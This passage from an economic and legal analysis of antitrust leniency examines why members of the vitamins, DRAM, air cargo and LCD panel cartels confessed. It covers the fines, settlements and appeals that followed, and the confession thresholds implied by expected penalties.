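Rhône-Poulenc escaped prosecution in the United States but not in Canada, where it pleaded guilty in September 1999 alongside Roche, BASF, Daiichi and Eisai. In the November 1999 settlement, it and six other makers agreed to pay American business customers $1.18 billion, including more than $120 million for the customers' lawyers. California Healthline's *Vitamin Cartel* put Rhône-Poulenc's share at about $86.8 million and the three leading firms' combined share at about $900 million.

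Rhône-Poulenc thus paid nearly 10 percent of the three firms' total. By Connor's figures, it held about 11 percent of their combined world market share around 1990. Its share of American sales may have been different, but the comparison suggests that its customers gave it little or no discount for confessing. Congress did not limit leniency applicants' damages until 2004.

The settlement was to refund customers an average of 18 to 20 percent of what they had spent on vitamins between 1990 and 1998. If the cartel had raised prices by about 25 percent, a 20 percent refund would repay customers' losses but not give them the triple damages that the law allowed. Six of the makers reached a further settlement in October 2000, according to the Honolulu Star-Bulletin (2000). Buyers outside the United States also sued in American courts, and their case, *Empagran*, reached the Supreme Court in 2004.

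### Immunity in Brussels

Rhône-Poulenc was only the third vitamin maker to contact the Commission, on 12 May 1999. Roche had written on 4 May and BASF on 6 May, and both promised to cooperate but sent no evidence. On 19 May, the day before the American announcement, Rhône-Poulenc delivered a written account of the cartels in vitamins A and E, and it added more on 25 May. The Commission's decision names Aventis, which did not yet exist at the time, as the recipient of the immunity.

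Under the leniency rules of the time, the Commission granted immunity to the first firm to supply decisive evidence, provided it had not instigated the cartel or played a determining role in it. Rhône-Poulenc met both conditions for vitamins A and E, and the Commission cancelled its whole fine for those vitamins. Aventis argued that Roche and BASF had hurried to the Commission only after learning that Aventis was cooperating with the US authorities.

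Rhône-Poulenc took a considerable risk by waiting about three months after approaching the Division to go to the Commission. For six other products, Roche and BASF were the first to supply decisive evidence. Their leading role barred them from immunity, and the Commission held that no other firm could receive it either, because no other firm had been first. If Roche had enclosed its evidence on vitamins A and E with its letter of 4 May, Rhône-Poulenc would have lost its immunity by the same reasoning. Rhône-Poulenc also did not learn the outcome until November 2001, because the Commission at that time told applicants how much leniency they would get only in its final decision.

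The immunity did not cover vitamin D3, where Rhône-Poulenc had played a small part as a customer of Solvay, another cartel member. Rhône-Poulenc's account of 19 May had dealt with vitamins A and E, and Roche supplied the decisive evidence on D3 in July. The Commission halved the fine because Rhône-Poulenc had been passive and took off another 10 percent because Aventis did not seriously dispute the facts. Aventis paid €5.04 million.

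The Commission fined the eight firms a total of €855 million, including €462 million for Roche and €296 million for BASF. It had first increased Roche's fine by 50 percent and BASF's by 35 percent because they had led the cartels, then halved the increased fines because both had cooperated. Five other firms paid nothing because their offences were too old, as Agence Europe's *Commission imposes record fines for illegal agreements in vitamin sector* (2001) reported.

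Roche asked the Commission to deduct the fines Roche had already paid in the United States and Canada. The Commission refused, saying its fine punished only the harm to competition in Europe. A firm in a worldwide cartel therefore risked a separate fine from each authority that found out, and confessing to one did not protect it from the others.

### Whether the cartel paid anyway

Connor accepts that no antitrust offenders had ever paid more in absolute terms, but he argues that even these penalties were too small to deter the firms from colluding again, and he concludes that price-fixing pays. He puts the cartels' sales in the 1990s at $26.6 billion worldwide, including $7.6 billion in the United States. Connor (2008) also points out in *The Great Global Vitamins Conspiracies, 1985-1999* that the firms kept colluding through several public prosecutions of similar cartels, and that some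 of their own lawyers had tried hard to stop them.

The largest penalties came to about $2.8 billion, or roughly a tenth of the cartels' sales. American fines on Roche, BASF and the three Japanese firms totaled $862 million, the November 1999 settlement was $1.18 billion, and The Tan Sheet's *Vitamin price fixing* converted the European fines to $751 million. Adding the Canadian and Australian fines and the other settlements would raise the total somewhat. About 30 percent of the sales were outside North America and western Europe, and the firms paid far less in those markets. Japan and Switzerland, where several of the firms had their headquarters, only ordered them to stop.

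Whether a tenth of sales was more or less than the cartels' profit depends on what vitamins would have cost without the cartels. The Commission's figures allow a rough estimate for vitamins A and E in Europe. If prices would otherwise have stayed at their 1990 level, and were already at their 1998 level from 1994 on, the overcharge was 29 percent of what buyers paid for vitamin A and 40 percent for vitamin E. On combined European sales of about 1.8 billion ecus between 1994 and 1998, that comes to about 650 million ecus. The Commission's fines for the two vitamins were €334 million, about half the estimated overcharge.

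This estimate could easily be too high. Prices in 1990 were recovering from a price war, and costs and demand might have pushed them up without a cartel. The estimate also leaves out the overcharge before 1994 and any compensation that European buyers obtained. Still, the fines would match the overcharge for even those five years only if it were barely half the estimate, so Connor's conclusion looks sound for Europe. The conclusion is less certain for the United States, where fines and the main settlement came to about 27 percent of the cartels' sales.

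His verdict also concerns the money that companies paid, so it leaves open how far prison deters the executives who run cartels. Brönnimann's five months in prison may have deterred executives at other companies more than Roche's fine did.

Penalties too small to deter firms from joining a cartel can still lead a member to confess later. In the earlier example, exposure costs a firm $390 million. If the firm sees a 15 percent chance of exposure when it joins, it should expect to lose only $58.5 million, which is less than many cartels would earn. Once the chance reaches 30 percent, the same penalties make confessing the better choice. When Rhône-Poulenc joined the vitamins cartel, the largest American antitrust fines were a few million dollars. By 1999 it faced much larger fines and a grand jury already investigating vitamins.

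## The DRAM cartel, 1998 to 2010

Dynamic random access memory, or DRAM, is the type of chip that holds the data a computer is working on. Computers are by far its largest use, according to *ITC Votes to Continue Case* (2002), a notice from the US International Trade Commission. From 1998 to 2002, ten chipmakers coordinated the prices they quoted to the big makers of personal computers and servers. Micron, the cartel member that confessed, is based in Idaho, so only its report to the European Commission counts as a confession abroad. The four firms that later pleaded guilty in the United States were German, Korean and Japanese.

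### How the chipmakers coordinated their quotes

The DRAM makers were more loosely organized than the vitamins cartel. They mostly dealt with each other in pairs, exchanging secret information and coordinating price levels and quotations to large customers, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2010). The business magazine CFO reported that, according to American prosecutors, the firms agreed on prices in meetings and phone calls and exchanged sales figures that let them check on one another.

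The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2004) with Alfred Censullo, Micron's sales manager for upstate New York, shows how information about rivals' prices circulated inside the company. On a weekly call, Micron's regional managers recommended prices for the largest computer makers and discussed what rival suppliers would charge those customers in upcoming negotiations. Censullo, whose customers included IBM's server division, wrote some of the rivals' prices in his notebooks. If he knew, for example, that a rival was about to ask IBM for $4 a chip, he could ask for nearly as much and still win the order.

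### Subpoena or confession first?

A grand jury in San Francisco served a subpoena on Micron on or about 17 June 2002. Micron confirmed receiving it at the time and said it did not believe it had broken antitrust law, according to CRN's *Feds Investigate Four Chip Makers*. Cleary Gottlieb, the law firm that represented the Korean cartel member Hynix in Brussels, later gave a different order of events. Its *Commission Issues Its First Cartel Settlement Decision In The DRAM Case* (2010) says that a leniency application from Micron triggered the American investigation.

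The subpoena probably came before Micron confessed to DOJ. Micron's denial is weak evidence, since a firm that had secretly confessed might have said the same to avoid alerting its partners. The timing of its immunity application in Brussels is better evidence. Micron applied to the Commission on 29 August 2002, according to a presentation by a Commission official, Dekeyser, in *Putting the Settlement Procedure into Practice*. If Micron had confessed to DOJ before 17 June, it then spent more than ten weeks risking that another cartel member would apply first in Brussels, while the American inquiry was in the news. Rhône-Poulenc had taken a similar risk in 1999, so the timing is not proof.

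Prosecutors also had a reason to look at the industry without a tip. DRAM prices had risen sharply in 2001, and those increases were the department's concern, according to Pinsent Masons' *Memory chip makers in EU price fixing probe*.

Micron was probably cooperating by the end of 2002. That December, it supported DOJ's request to pause evidence-gathering in a separate case, against the chip designer Rambus, because of the grand jury's investigation (Micron 2002). The Commission granted Micron conditional immunity the same month.

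### Immunity after the investigation had begun

If the subpoena came first, Micron could qualify only for Type B leniency. A grand jury can demand documents long before prosecutors have enough evidence to convict anyone, so Type B can remain available for some time after an investigation becomes public. But each subpoenaed firm knows that the others have also learned of the investigation and may be calling their lawyers.

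The DRAM makers had little reason to trust one another by then. *United States v. Hynix Semiconductor, Inc* (Mutchnik and Casamassima, 2005), an article in the lawyers' journal *The Antitrust Source*, reports speculation that Hynix's competitors had started a price war in late 2001 to bankrupt it. Micron then nearly bought Hynix, but the deal collapsed in the spring of 2002. In June, Infineon of Germany complained to the European authorities that South Korea was subsidising its DRAM makers, and Micron's European subsidiary supported the complaint, according to a European Union regulation. Firms in open conflict should expect a higher chance that a partner will confess (r in the earlier formula).

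The subpoena also reduced the profit a firm could expect from staying silent. The charges and the Commission's decision date the end of the cartel to 15 June 2002, two days before Micron received the subpoena. In the first example, a firm that would owe triple damages even with immunity, as American law then required, should confess once the risk of exposure passes 54 percent. If the cartel has stopped, staying silent brings no further profit, and the threshold falls to 150/390, or 38 percent. The investigation therefore made confession more attractive even if the risk of exposure stayed the same.

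Type B leniency did not guarantee protection for Micron's staff, but in a 2006 summary of the case the U.S. Department of Justice mentioned charges against only one of them, Censullo, for obstruction. After Micron told its staff about the subpoena, he added words and symbols to his notes to change their meaning and withheld 14 pages on which the changes were obvious. He served six months of home detention, and Micron kept its immunity.

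Micron had immunity but showed no contrition in public. According to PowerPulse's *Micron Technology Reports It Will Not Be Penalized*, its chief executive, Steve Appleton, said in 2004 that the firm had been giving evidence and would not be fined. He also said that nobody could control DRAM prices without controlling the whole market, and called the department's view of contacts between competitors "theoretical".

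### The foreign firms plead guilty

More than two years passed before another member admitted guilt. In September 2004, Infineon agreed to pay $160 million, then the third-largest American antitrust fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Infineon Technologies AG Agrees to Plead Guilty* (2004). In December, four of its executives, three of them German citizens, agreed to prison terms of four to six months and fines of $250,000 each, according to the department's *Four Infineon Technologies Executives Agree to Plead Guilty* (2004).

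Hynix agreed to pay a $185 million fine in April 2005, and Samsung agreed to pay $300 million that October. Elpida, a Japanese joint venture of NEC and Hitachi, agreed to pay $84 million in January 2006. Executives of all three firms went to jail, according to Cleary Gottlieb. The four companies' fines came to almost $730 million.

With immunity gone, these firms had to choose between cooperating for a lower penalty and waiting for prosecutors to build a case with Micron's evidence. According to *Measuring the Value of Second-In Cooperation in Corporate Plea Negotiations* (Hammond 2006), the Division usually gave the second firm to cooperate 30 to 35 percent off the minimum fine under the sentencing guidelines. Later firms got smaller discounts, and prosecutors might calculate them from a point higher in the guideline range. On the $200 million fine in the earlier example, the second firm's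 discount is worth $60–70 million.

Early cooperation also protected more of a firm's staff. Plea agreements normally promise not to prosecute employees who cooperate, but prosecutors can exclude particular people, and these exclusions are known as carve-outs. Infineon, the second firm to cooperate, had four carve-outs, Hynix, the third, had five, and Samsung, the fourth, had seven. Hammond's policy would produce this order, though Samsung may also have had more guilty executives.

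The executives who pleaded guilty also received shorter sentences than most. *An Update of the Antitrust Division's Criminal Enforcement Program* (Hammond, 2005) put the Division's average jail sentence over the previous three years at about 19 months, and Infineon's four executives received far less.

Marshall, Marx and Mezzetti (2013) point out in *What Next?* that firms already under prosecution can also negotiate narrow pleas, which reduce the damages customers can win in follow-on lawsuits. Infineon (2004) told investors that it was pleading guilty to a "single and limited charge", covering July 1999 to June 2002. The charge against Elpida covered a period starting three months earlier, according to Internet News' *Elpida to Plead Guilty to Price Fixing*, and the Commission dated the whole cartel from July 1998.

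Under the Amnesty Plus policy, a firm that had failed to get immunity in one cartel could get it in a second by reporting that cartel, and also receive a larger discount on its fine in the first. About half of the Division's international investigations in 2006 had begun with evidence from an inquiry into a different market. Samsung, which paid the largest DRAM fine, later received immunity in the LCD panel cartel.

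### Pricing Hynix's cooperation

Hynix's plea shows how these rewards worked. American guidelines start with 20 percent of the sales affected by the cartel and multiply that by a factor for the firm's culpability. Mutchnik and Casamassima report affected sales of $839 million for Hynix and a minimum fine of $268.5 million, which implies a factor of 1.6. Hynix paid 31 percent less than that minimum.

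The real saving was larger, because when a firm's confession reveals that a cartel was broader than prosecutors knew, the Division leaves the newly revealed sales out of the calculation. Hammond cited Hynix as a firm that had benefited from this practice, so the $839 million probably understates the sales that the cartel affected.

Officially, Hynix received the lower fine because it could not afford a higher one. Mutchnik and Casamassima doubted this, because Hynix had earned an operating profit of about $420 million in the last quarter of 2004 and had assured investors that the fine would not hurt its results. The two lawyers assumed that the third firm to cooperate would normally get a 25 percent discount, which would have made the fine $201 million, so they valued the special treatment at $16 million. They suspected that the Division had cited Hynix's finances so that it could close the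 deal without setting a precedent for larger cooperation discounts. They had helped represent another company in the investigation, so they had an interest in how generous such discounts were, but Hynix's profit supports their doubts.

The $16 million figure leaves out the payment terms. Hynix paid $10 million at first and the remaining $175 million over five years without interest. If it paid that remainder in equal yearly instalments and would otherwise have borrowed at 5 percent, the terms saved it about $23 million more. Prosecutors evidently had considerable discretion to reward a firm that was too late for immunity.

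### The first settled cartel case in Brussels

On 19 May 2010 the Commission found that ten producers had taken part in the cartel and fined nine of them, all but Micron, a total of €331 million. Five of the nine had applied for leniency between December 2003 and February 2006, and the Commission reduced their fines.

| Firm | US fine ($ million) | EU fine (€ million) | EU leniency reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
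| Micron | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Infineon | 160 | 56.7 | 45% |
| Hynix | 185 | 51.5 | 27% |
| Samsung | 300 | 145.7 | 18% |
| Elpida, NEC and Hitachi | 84 | 41.3 | 18%, except on fines for Hitachi's own conduct and part of the joint venture's |
| Toshiba | none | 17.6 | none |
| Mitsubishi | none | 16.6 | none |
| Nanya | none | 1.8 | none |

This was the first cartel case the Commission settled. Its settlement procedure, introduced in 2008, takes 10 percent off the fine of a firm that admits liability and gives up an oral hearing and full access to the file. All nine fined firms settled. The procedure saves the Commission time, and a firm that has admitted the facts is less likely to appeal.

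The Commission adds the settlement discount to any leniency reduction. Samsung's two discounts totaled 28 percent of a fine that would otherwise have been €202.4 million, and Infineon's totaled 55 percent of one that would have been €126 million. If Infineon had settled without seeking leniency, it would have paid €113.4 million, twice its actual fine.

The Commission's fines totaled about 57 percent of the American fines at the exchange rate Cleary Gottlieb used. The firm estimated that the European DRAM market was about 60 percent of the size of the American market, which accounts for most of the difference. The Commission's fines were therefore a serious threat to a DRAM maker's finances.

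### Eight years to a decision

The Commission took almost eight years to decide the DRAM case, compared with two and a half for the vitamins case, although it had leniency applications from six cartel members by February 2006. Cleary Gottlieb suggested that from mid-2007 the Commission held the case back to test the coming settlement procedure. Settlement talks then took most of 2009, as both sides learned how the procedure worked, and a change of commissioners caused further delay.

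This leaves the first five years unexplained. The Commission carried out no inspections, perhaps because the American subpoenas had already alerted the firms. The cartel had also ended, and between 2004 and 2006 the DOJ was still negotiating pleas with the same firms. Officials in Brussels may have seen little urgency, but that is speculation.

Firms fear a fine less when it is due later. For a firm that can earn 8 percent a year on its money, a fine due in almost eight years is equivalent to paying about 55 percent of it today. If damages are due equally late, the threshold for confessing in the Commission-only example rises from 44 to 64 percent, because the firm still gets the profit from staying silent immediately.

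Waiting also left the firms that sought reductions uncertain about their fines. The Department of Justice has explained that most companies in the United States learn how much their cooperation will reduce their fines before they finish cooperating. Infineon knew its American fine in 2004, but the Commission told firms the likely range of their European fines only at the third round of settlement meetings in 2009. Micron was better off than these firms, and than Rhône-Poulenc had been in the vitamins case, because it received conditional immunity less than four months after applying.

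The slow pace probably had little effect on Micron's own choice. By August 2002 the American inquiry had ended the cartel's profits, and customers were likely to sue whether or not Micron went to Brussels. If Micron had already confessed to DOJ, or was about to, a second confession would cost it little more than lawyers' fees and would remove the risk of a European fine, however late that fine might come. Although the American investigation was public, the next cartel member did not apply in Brussels until more than 15 months after Micron.

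## The air cargo cartel, 1999 to 2026

In December 2005 the German airline Lufthansa told the European Commission that cargo airlines had been coordinating surcharges around the world for six years. Lufthansa seems to have confessed before any authority was investigating the airlines, since there is no public sign of an earlier investigation. By contrast, American investigators had been looking at the vitamins industry for more than a year when Rhône-Poulenc confessed, and Micron had probably already received a subpoena when it came forward.

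### How the airlines aligned their surcharges

Airlines sell most of their cargo space to freight forwarders, which arrange transport for companies with goods to ship. The two sides negotiate a rate per kilo, and the airline adds surcharges. The European Commission's *Case AT.39258* (2017) traces the fuel surcharge to a formula drafted in 1997 by IATA, the airlines' trade association. The formula used a fuel price index set at 100 for the June 1996 price of 53.5 US cents a gallon. All members would add a surcharge if the index stayed above 130 (about 70 cents) for two weeks, and drop it if the index stayed below 110 (about 59 cents) for two weeks. The US Department of Transportation rejected the plan in March 2000, so airlines set up their own formulas, most of them very similar and published online.

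The formula didn't oblige any airline to add the surcharge, and an airline that left it off could win customers. When the index passed 130 in December 1999, a manager at the Scandinavian airline SAS emailed several competitors to ask whether they were considering a surcharge. Lufthansa answered that it was reluctant to go first but would follow if its big competitors did. Air France announced a surcharge on 20 December, and Lufthansa did the same on 28 December.

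From then on the airlines mostly coordinated by phone. Shortly before the index reached a trigger point, managers made what some of them called "comfort calls" to check that the others would apply the change in full and on the same date. One airline had about 40 calls with each of four competitors between 2003 and 2005. In Hong Kong and Switzerland, airlines also coordinated surcharges through their local associations. The airlines knew the risk. In January 2000, the SAS head office told its Helsinki staff not to mention other carriers in a letter to forwarders because of "anti-trust watching authorities".

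The airlines added a security surcharge in October 2001, after the attacks of 11 September, and coordinated it in the same way. They also agreed not to pay forwarders commission on either surcharge. If an airline paid a forwarder 5 percent commission on a surcharge of 50 cents a kilo, the forwarder would get back 2.5 cents, and a competitor could win the business by offering 10 percent. Refusing to pay commission prevented this hidden discounting and let the airlines keep the whole surcharge.

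### What prompted Lufthansa to confess

Lufthansa applied for immunity on 7 December 2005, on behalf of itself, its cargo subsidiary and Swiss International Air Lines. The Commission's published account of the application gives no reason for it.

The most likely trigger for Lufthansa's application was its takeover of Swiss, though this is a guess based on the dates. Lufthansa announced the takeover in March 2005 and raised its stake to 49 percent in July, less than five months before the application. Lawyers combining the two airlines might well have found records from both sides of the same phone calls. The takeover also exposed Lufthansa to liability for a second member of the cartel, whose managers had their own memories and files. Unlike Rhône-Poulenc, whose confession lawyers attributed to a pending merger review, Lufthansa had no review to protect, because the American and European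 competition authorities had already approved the Swiss deal by July.

The 2004 American act that reduced the damages a successful leniency applicant owed also raised the maximum prison term for price-fixing from three years to ten. The act made confession more attractive to every airline in the cartel, so it cannot explain why Lufthansa was the one that confessed.

The size of the cartel may have mattered more. American prosecutors charged 22 airlines. In the earlier example, a firm with four partners, each 5 percent likely to confess, faced a 19 percent chance that at least one would. With 20 such partners, the chance rises to 64 percent, and even if each is only 1 percent likely to confess, it is 18 percent. A firm in a cartel that large could reasonably worry about exposure even when there was no sign of an investigation.

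Lufthansa had been an active member of the cartel. It collected information on other airlines' plans and passed it on, for example by telling one competitor what British Airways intended to do. This did not disqualify Lufthansa from immunity, because by 2005 the Commission had dropped the rule that denied Roche immunity for its leading role in the vitamins cartel.

Lufthansa confessed to a foreign state when it approached the US government. Its confession to the European Commission was not quite a confession abroad, because the Commission also enforces competition law in Germany, the airline's home country.

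### The raids of February 2006

The other airlines carried on for another ten weeks. On 14 and 15 February 2006, Commission officials made unannounced inspections at British Airways, Air France-KLM, Cargolux and SAS, and at the Frankfurt offices of several airlines from outside Europe, including Cathay Pacific, Japan Airlines and Singapore Airlines. The US Department of Justice later charged the Taiwanese airline EVA with a conspiracy lasting until at least 14 February. That date matches the first day of the European inspections, which is consistent with the American and European authorities having coordinated their operations.

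British Airways applied for leniency in Brussels 13 days after the first raid. Eight more airlines had applied by early August, and two others followed in 2007. The Commission's fine reductions roughly followed the order in which the airlines applied. According to Aviation24.be, Japan Airlines, the third to apply after the raids, got 25 percent off. Cathay Pacific and LAN of Chile, the fifth and sixth, got 20 percent, and SAS and Cargolux, the next two, got 15 percent. Singapore Airlines got no reduction on its fine of €74.8 million.

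### Penalties by authority

| Authority | Outcome | Fines | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Justice | 22 airlines and 21 executives charged | more than $1.8 billion | by 2011 |
| European Commission | 19 companies found liable, three of them in the Lufthansa group | €776 million, later reduced | 2017, replacing a 2010 decision |
| Swiss Competition Commission (COMCO) | 11 airlines fined | 11 million Swiss francs | December 2013 |
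| Federal Court of Australia | Qantas penalised; cases against other airlines followed | A$20 million for Qantas | by 2011 |

Authorities in Canada and South Korea fined members of the cartel too.

The American fines were by far the largest. Air France-KLM agreed to pay $350 million, and British Airways and Korean Air paid $300 million each, according to FreightWaves' *5 more airlines plead guilty in DOJ freight price fixing probe*. The US Department of Justice reported that American courts had also sent four executives to prison by late 2011. Italy later extradited a Martinair executive to the United States.

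Lufthansa and Swiss had full immunity in the United States and the EU, as King & Wood Mallesons noted. If the Antitrust Division had no open investigation when Lufthansa approached it, Type A leniency would also have protected the airline's cooperating staff. Lufthansa also had immunity in Switzerland, where COMCO opened its case because of the airline's report. Lufthansa had to apply to each authority separately.

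The Swiss fines were small. Some of Switzerland's air transport treaties allow airlines to coordinate their rates, so COMCO treated agreements on those routes as lawful, though the same conduct could be an offence on other routes.

### What Lufthansa saved and what it paid

The fines on other airlines give a rough idea of what Lufthansa avoided. Lufthansa and Swiss together earned about €3.07 billion from cargo in 2005, against €2.49 billion for Air France-KLM in its 2004–05 financial year. If Lufthansa's American fine had been the same share of cargo revenue as Air France-KLM's, it would have paid about $430 million. In Europe, Cargolux's fine was about 7 percent of its 2005 cargo revenue, and SAS's was nearly 20 percent. At those rates, Lufthansa would have paid between about €210 million and €600 million. Fines depend on an airline's sales on particular routes, so these figures show only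 the likely order of magnitude.

Immunity did not stop customers from suing. In September 2006, nine months after it applied in Brussels, Lufthansa agreed to pay $85 million to settle American class actions against itself and Swiss (Breaking Travel News, *Lufthansa settles price fixing suits*). The German state railway, Deutsche Bahn, which owned a large freight forwarder, claimed more than $1.5 billion from 11 airlines in a German court. Lufthansa's part of the original claim was $160 million, according to *DB and Lufthansa reach settlement over price-fixing saga* (Kauffman, 2019). Deutsche Bahn and Lufthansa settled in 2019 for an undisclosed sum that German media believed was considerably lower.

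Lufthansa's known damages were between $85 million and $245 million, and the fines it avoided were about $690 million, based on the lower European estimate. By the earlier formula, confession was the better choice once the risk of exposure passed 11 to 26 percent. This assumes that damages would have been no higher without leniency, and it leaves out prison and any further profit from the cartel. Triple damages and the threat of prison would lower the threshold, while further cartel profits would raise it. Lufthansa could not have known these numbers in 2005, but the largest American antitrust fine was already $500 million, so fines of this size would have seemed plausible.

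### Two decisions and three rounds of appeals

The Commission issued its first decision on 9 November 2010. *Airfreight cartel* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) puts the fines at about €790 million. Other accounts give €799 million, and the difference is probably the fine on Qantas, the only airline that did not appeal.

In December 2015 the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, annulled the decision for the airlines that had appealed, in whole or in part depending on what each had asked for. Macfarlanes' *Final boarding call* (2026) explains the error. The Commission's reasoning described one worldwide cartel involving every airline, but its formal ruling listed four separate infringements, and only some of the airlines had taken part in all four. So the airlines could not tell exactly what they were liable for. The court did not decide whether they had fixed prices.

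The Commission corrected the contradiction and fined the airlines again in March 2017, for a total of €776 million. The airlines appealed again. In 2022 the General Court rejected seven of the 13 appeals and partly upheld six, cutting the total by about €45 million.

Some of the successful airlines won because the Commission had fined them too late for flights within Europe. The Commission must impose a fine within ten years of the end of a cartel, not counting time spent in court on the same conduct. For several airlines, the 2010 decision had not covered flights within Europe, so their appeals against it did not pause the time limit for those flights, which expired in February 2016. Cathay Pacific's fine fell from €57.1 million to €47.1 million for this reason, according to Monckton Chambers' *EU General Court reduces Cathay Pacific Air Cargo Fine by €10 million* (2022). Air Canada and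 Singapore Airlines tried the same argument in their next appeal, but the Court of Justice held that they should have raised it earlier.

SAS's defence that a government was responsible partly succeeded, because the Thai aviation department had set the surcharge on flights from Thailand and SAS had no choice about the rate. The same defence failed for Hong Kong, Japan, India and Singapore. The Court of Justice later confirmed that a foreign government's encouragement does not excuse airlines that could still have acted independently.

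On 26 February 2026 the Court of Justice dismissed 12 of the 13 remaining appeals and confirmed that the Commission could punish price-fixing on flights into Europe. It also held that an airline could be liable for routes it did not fly if it had knowingly contributed to the common plan. Only SAS benefited, with its fines falling from about €70 million to €63 million. The General Court had added revenue from domestic flights to the basis for SAS's fines because it assumed the same had been done for the other airlines. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026) says there was no evidence for that assumption.

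### Why an immune airline appealed

Although Lufthansa had no fine to reduce, it appealed against both decisions, winning in 2015 and losing in 2022 and 2026. It was most likely trying to limit follow-on damages claims. National courts in the EU may not contradict a Commission decision that a firm broke competition law, so customers who rely on such a decision only have to prove their losses. They can claim for more shipments if the decision finds a wider infringement.

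Lufthansa's arguments fit this explanation. It challenged the Commission's power over flights into Europe and the finding that all the conduct formed a single infringement. If it had won on the first point, claimants could no longer have relied on the decision for cargo flown in from other continents. The single infringement finding mattered because cartel members can be jointly liable for each other's overcharges. Lufthansa also had reason to fear that, if it did not appeal, the finding would still bind it even if the other airlines got the decision overturned, as happened to Qantas.

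Appealing also seems to have posed little risk to Lufthansa's immunity. After Lufthansa won its appeal in 2015, the Commission had to issue a new decision against it and again set its fine at zero. By 2026 Lufthansa had settled with Deutsche Bahn and the American class, so the last appeal may have been worth less to it than the first.

### Whether litigation is an alternative to confession

The European appeals offer little support for staying silent and, if caught, fighting the fine in court. Fifteen years of litigation reduced the total fines by roughly 8 percent, from about €790 million to about €724 million, before legal costs. In the first worked example, an 8 percent lower fine raises the threshold for confessing only from 28 to 29 percent. Air Canada and SAS also appear to have paid their fines during the litigation, since Macfarlanes mentions recent court cases they brought over interest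 on the annulled fines.

The long case burdened Lufthansa less than the other airlines because it had conditional immunity and an American settlement by September 2006. Even so, it faced lawsuits and a changing infringement decision for many years. A firm considering confession should therefore budget for lawyers and damages long after the threat of a fine has gone.

A firm that applies for leniency should also expect its confession to be permanent. In February 2017, almost ten years after applying, Air Canada told the Commission that it was withdrawing its application and asked it to remove the evidence from the file. The Commission refused. It said that applicants know their evidence may be used against them even if their fine is not reduced, and that they have no right to take it back. Air Canada now disputed whether EU law covered flights to and from other continents for the whole life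 of the cartel. The courts did not settle the question for inbound flights until 2026, but a firm that wants to be the first to confess has to apply before such questions are settled.

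## The LCD panel cartel and the AU Optronics trial, 2001 to 2014

While American prosecutors were investigating Samsung over DRAM, the company was also fixing the prices of LCD panels, the flat screens in laptops, monitors and televisions. Its partners were LG Display, also of Korea, and four Taiwanese firms: AU Optronics, Chunghwa Picture Tubes, Chi Mei Optoelectronics and HannStar. At a meeting in July 2004, an LG sales manager reminded the others of the DRAM case and asked them to put as little as possible in writing. Two years later LG reported the panel cartel to the US Department of Justice (DOJ), but Samsung received immunity. AU Optronics was the only member to fight the American charges at trial.

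### The crystal meetings

The cartel began on 14 September 2001, when senior executives of the four Taiwanese firms met in a Taipei hotel room. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States*, filed when AU Optronics appealed, describes their plan to hold prices in October and try to raise them in November. AU Optronics suggested inviting the two Korean firms, and both sent people to a second meeting a week later. The six firms then met about once a month until early 2006. They called these crystal meetings, after the product.

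The firms took turns as host. The host asked each firm for its target price for every standard panel size and wrote the answers on a whiteboard, and the managers talked until they agreed. One manager told the jury that if four firms wanted to raise the price of a 15-inch panel by $5 and two wanted $3, the chairman would propose $5, and that increase was adopted unless somebody objected. Chief executives held their own meetings, at first every quarter, to deal with problems the sales managers could not solve. According to King & Wood Mallesons' *Heads-up to price fixing conspirators* (2012), the firms also exchanged internal reports on production, shipping, supply and demand.

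The managers paid special attention to Dell and HP, which they called "index companies". They reasoned that if these two accepted a price increase, the rest of the market would too.

Members used the meetings to check on one another. The minutes for October 2001 record that prices had reached the target of about $205, and that the other members had rebuked two firms for applying the increase only partly. Members also set up what they called a "Hot Line", so that when a buyer claimed a rival had quoted less, the seller could phone the rival to check. Members might also sell panels cheaply to their own sister companies, some of which made monitors and televisions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Sentencing Memorandum* (2012) cites notes of the first meeting showing that members capped discounts on such sales at 3 percent.

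The cartel estimated that it had raised the price of a 15-inch panel by $60 in its first eight months. Keith Leffler, the prosecutors' economist, later compared the prices in the meeting notes with invoices and found that they matched almost perfectly, according to his report filed by the U.S. Department of Justice (2012). That alone is weak evidence of harm, because the prices would also match if the managers had only described the market accurately. His comparison of profit margins is stronger evidence. The six firms earned $53 more per panel during the period of the group meetings than they did afterwards, on an average price of $205, though changes in demand or capacity could explain part of that gap.

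The cartel was weaker than the vitamin cartel because it had no sales quotas. The members discussed limiting production, but Leffler found that they never managed to set output quotas or divide up customers. High prices therefore left them with unsold panels, which pushed prices down again. According to Leffler, the notes of some meetings near the bottom of such a price slump, including those of September and October 2002, do not show the members discussing prices for specific products.

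The cartel's members hid their meetings from the start. They changed hotels each time, announced the location shortly beforehand and staggered their arrivals. When rumours spread in 2005 that Dell and HP had found out, they sent lower-ranking staff and moved the meetings to tea houses and karaoke bars. In early 2006 they stopped meeting as a group, but pairs of firms kept meeting in Taipei cafes until that November.

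### How Samsung came to confess

In October 2005 Samsung agreed to the largest fine in the DRAM case, so it knew the penalty for confessing late. Yet it stayed in the panel cartel, and at a crystal meeting that November it was still giving target prices for 17-inch monitor panels.

The date of Samsung's confession is uncertain. The European Commission's *Commission fines six LCD panel producers €648 million for price fixing cartel* (2010) confirms that Samsung was the first to provide information but gives no date. According to Leffler's report, Samsung handed over sales data under an amnesty agreement, and LG approached DOJ on 13 July 2006 to report its own part. LG later had to plead guilty, so another company had probably already claimed amnesty by then. Samsung would therefore have come forward between the end of 2005 and mid-July 2006, months before the FBI raided AU Optronics' offices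 in Houston that December. The FBI relied on an informant whom prosecutors did not name in their brief.

In an email of 29 June 2006, an AU Optronics employee wrote that he had visited Samsung, and that Samsung hoped his firm would follow its pricing strategy for notebook panels. The email makes it harder to tell when Samsung confessed. If Samsung had not confessed by then, it did so less than two weeks before LG. If it had, its sales staff either did not know or were acting normally to avoid alerting the other cartel members.

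Samsung's motive has to be inferred from its position. Without leniency, it would probably have faced a very large fine. LG paid $400 million even after a generous discount. The Korean authority later fined Samsung 48 percent more than LG, and the same ratio in the United States would have meant a fine of about $590 million. The comparison is rough because each authority looked at sales in its own market. Samsung's DRAM conviction would also have counted against it, because the American guidelines raise a firm's culpability score for past offences.

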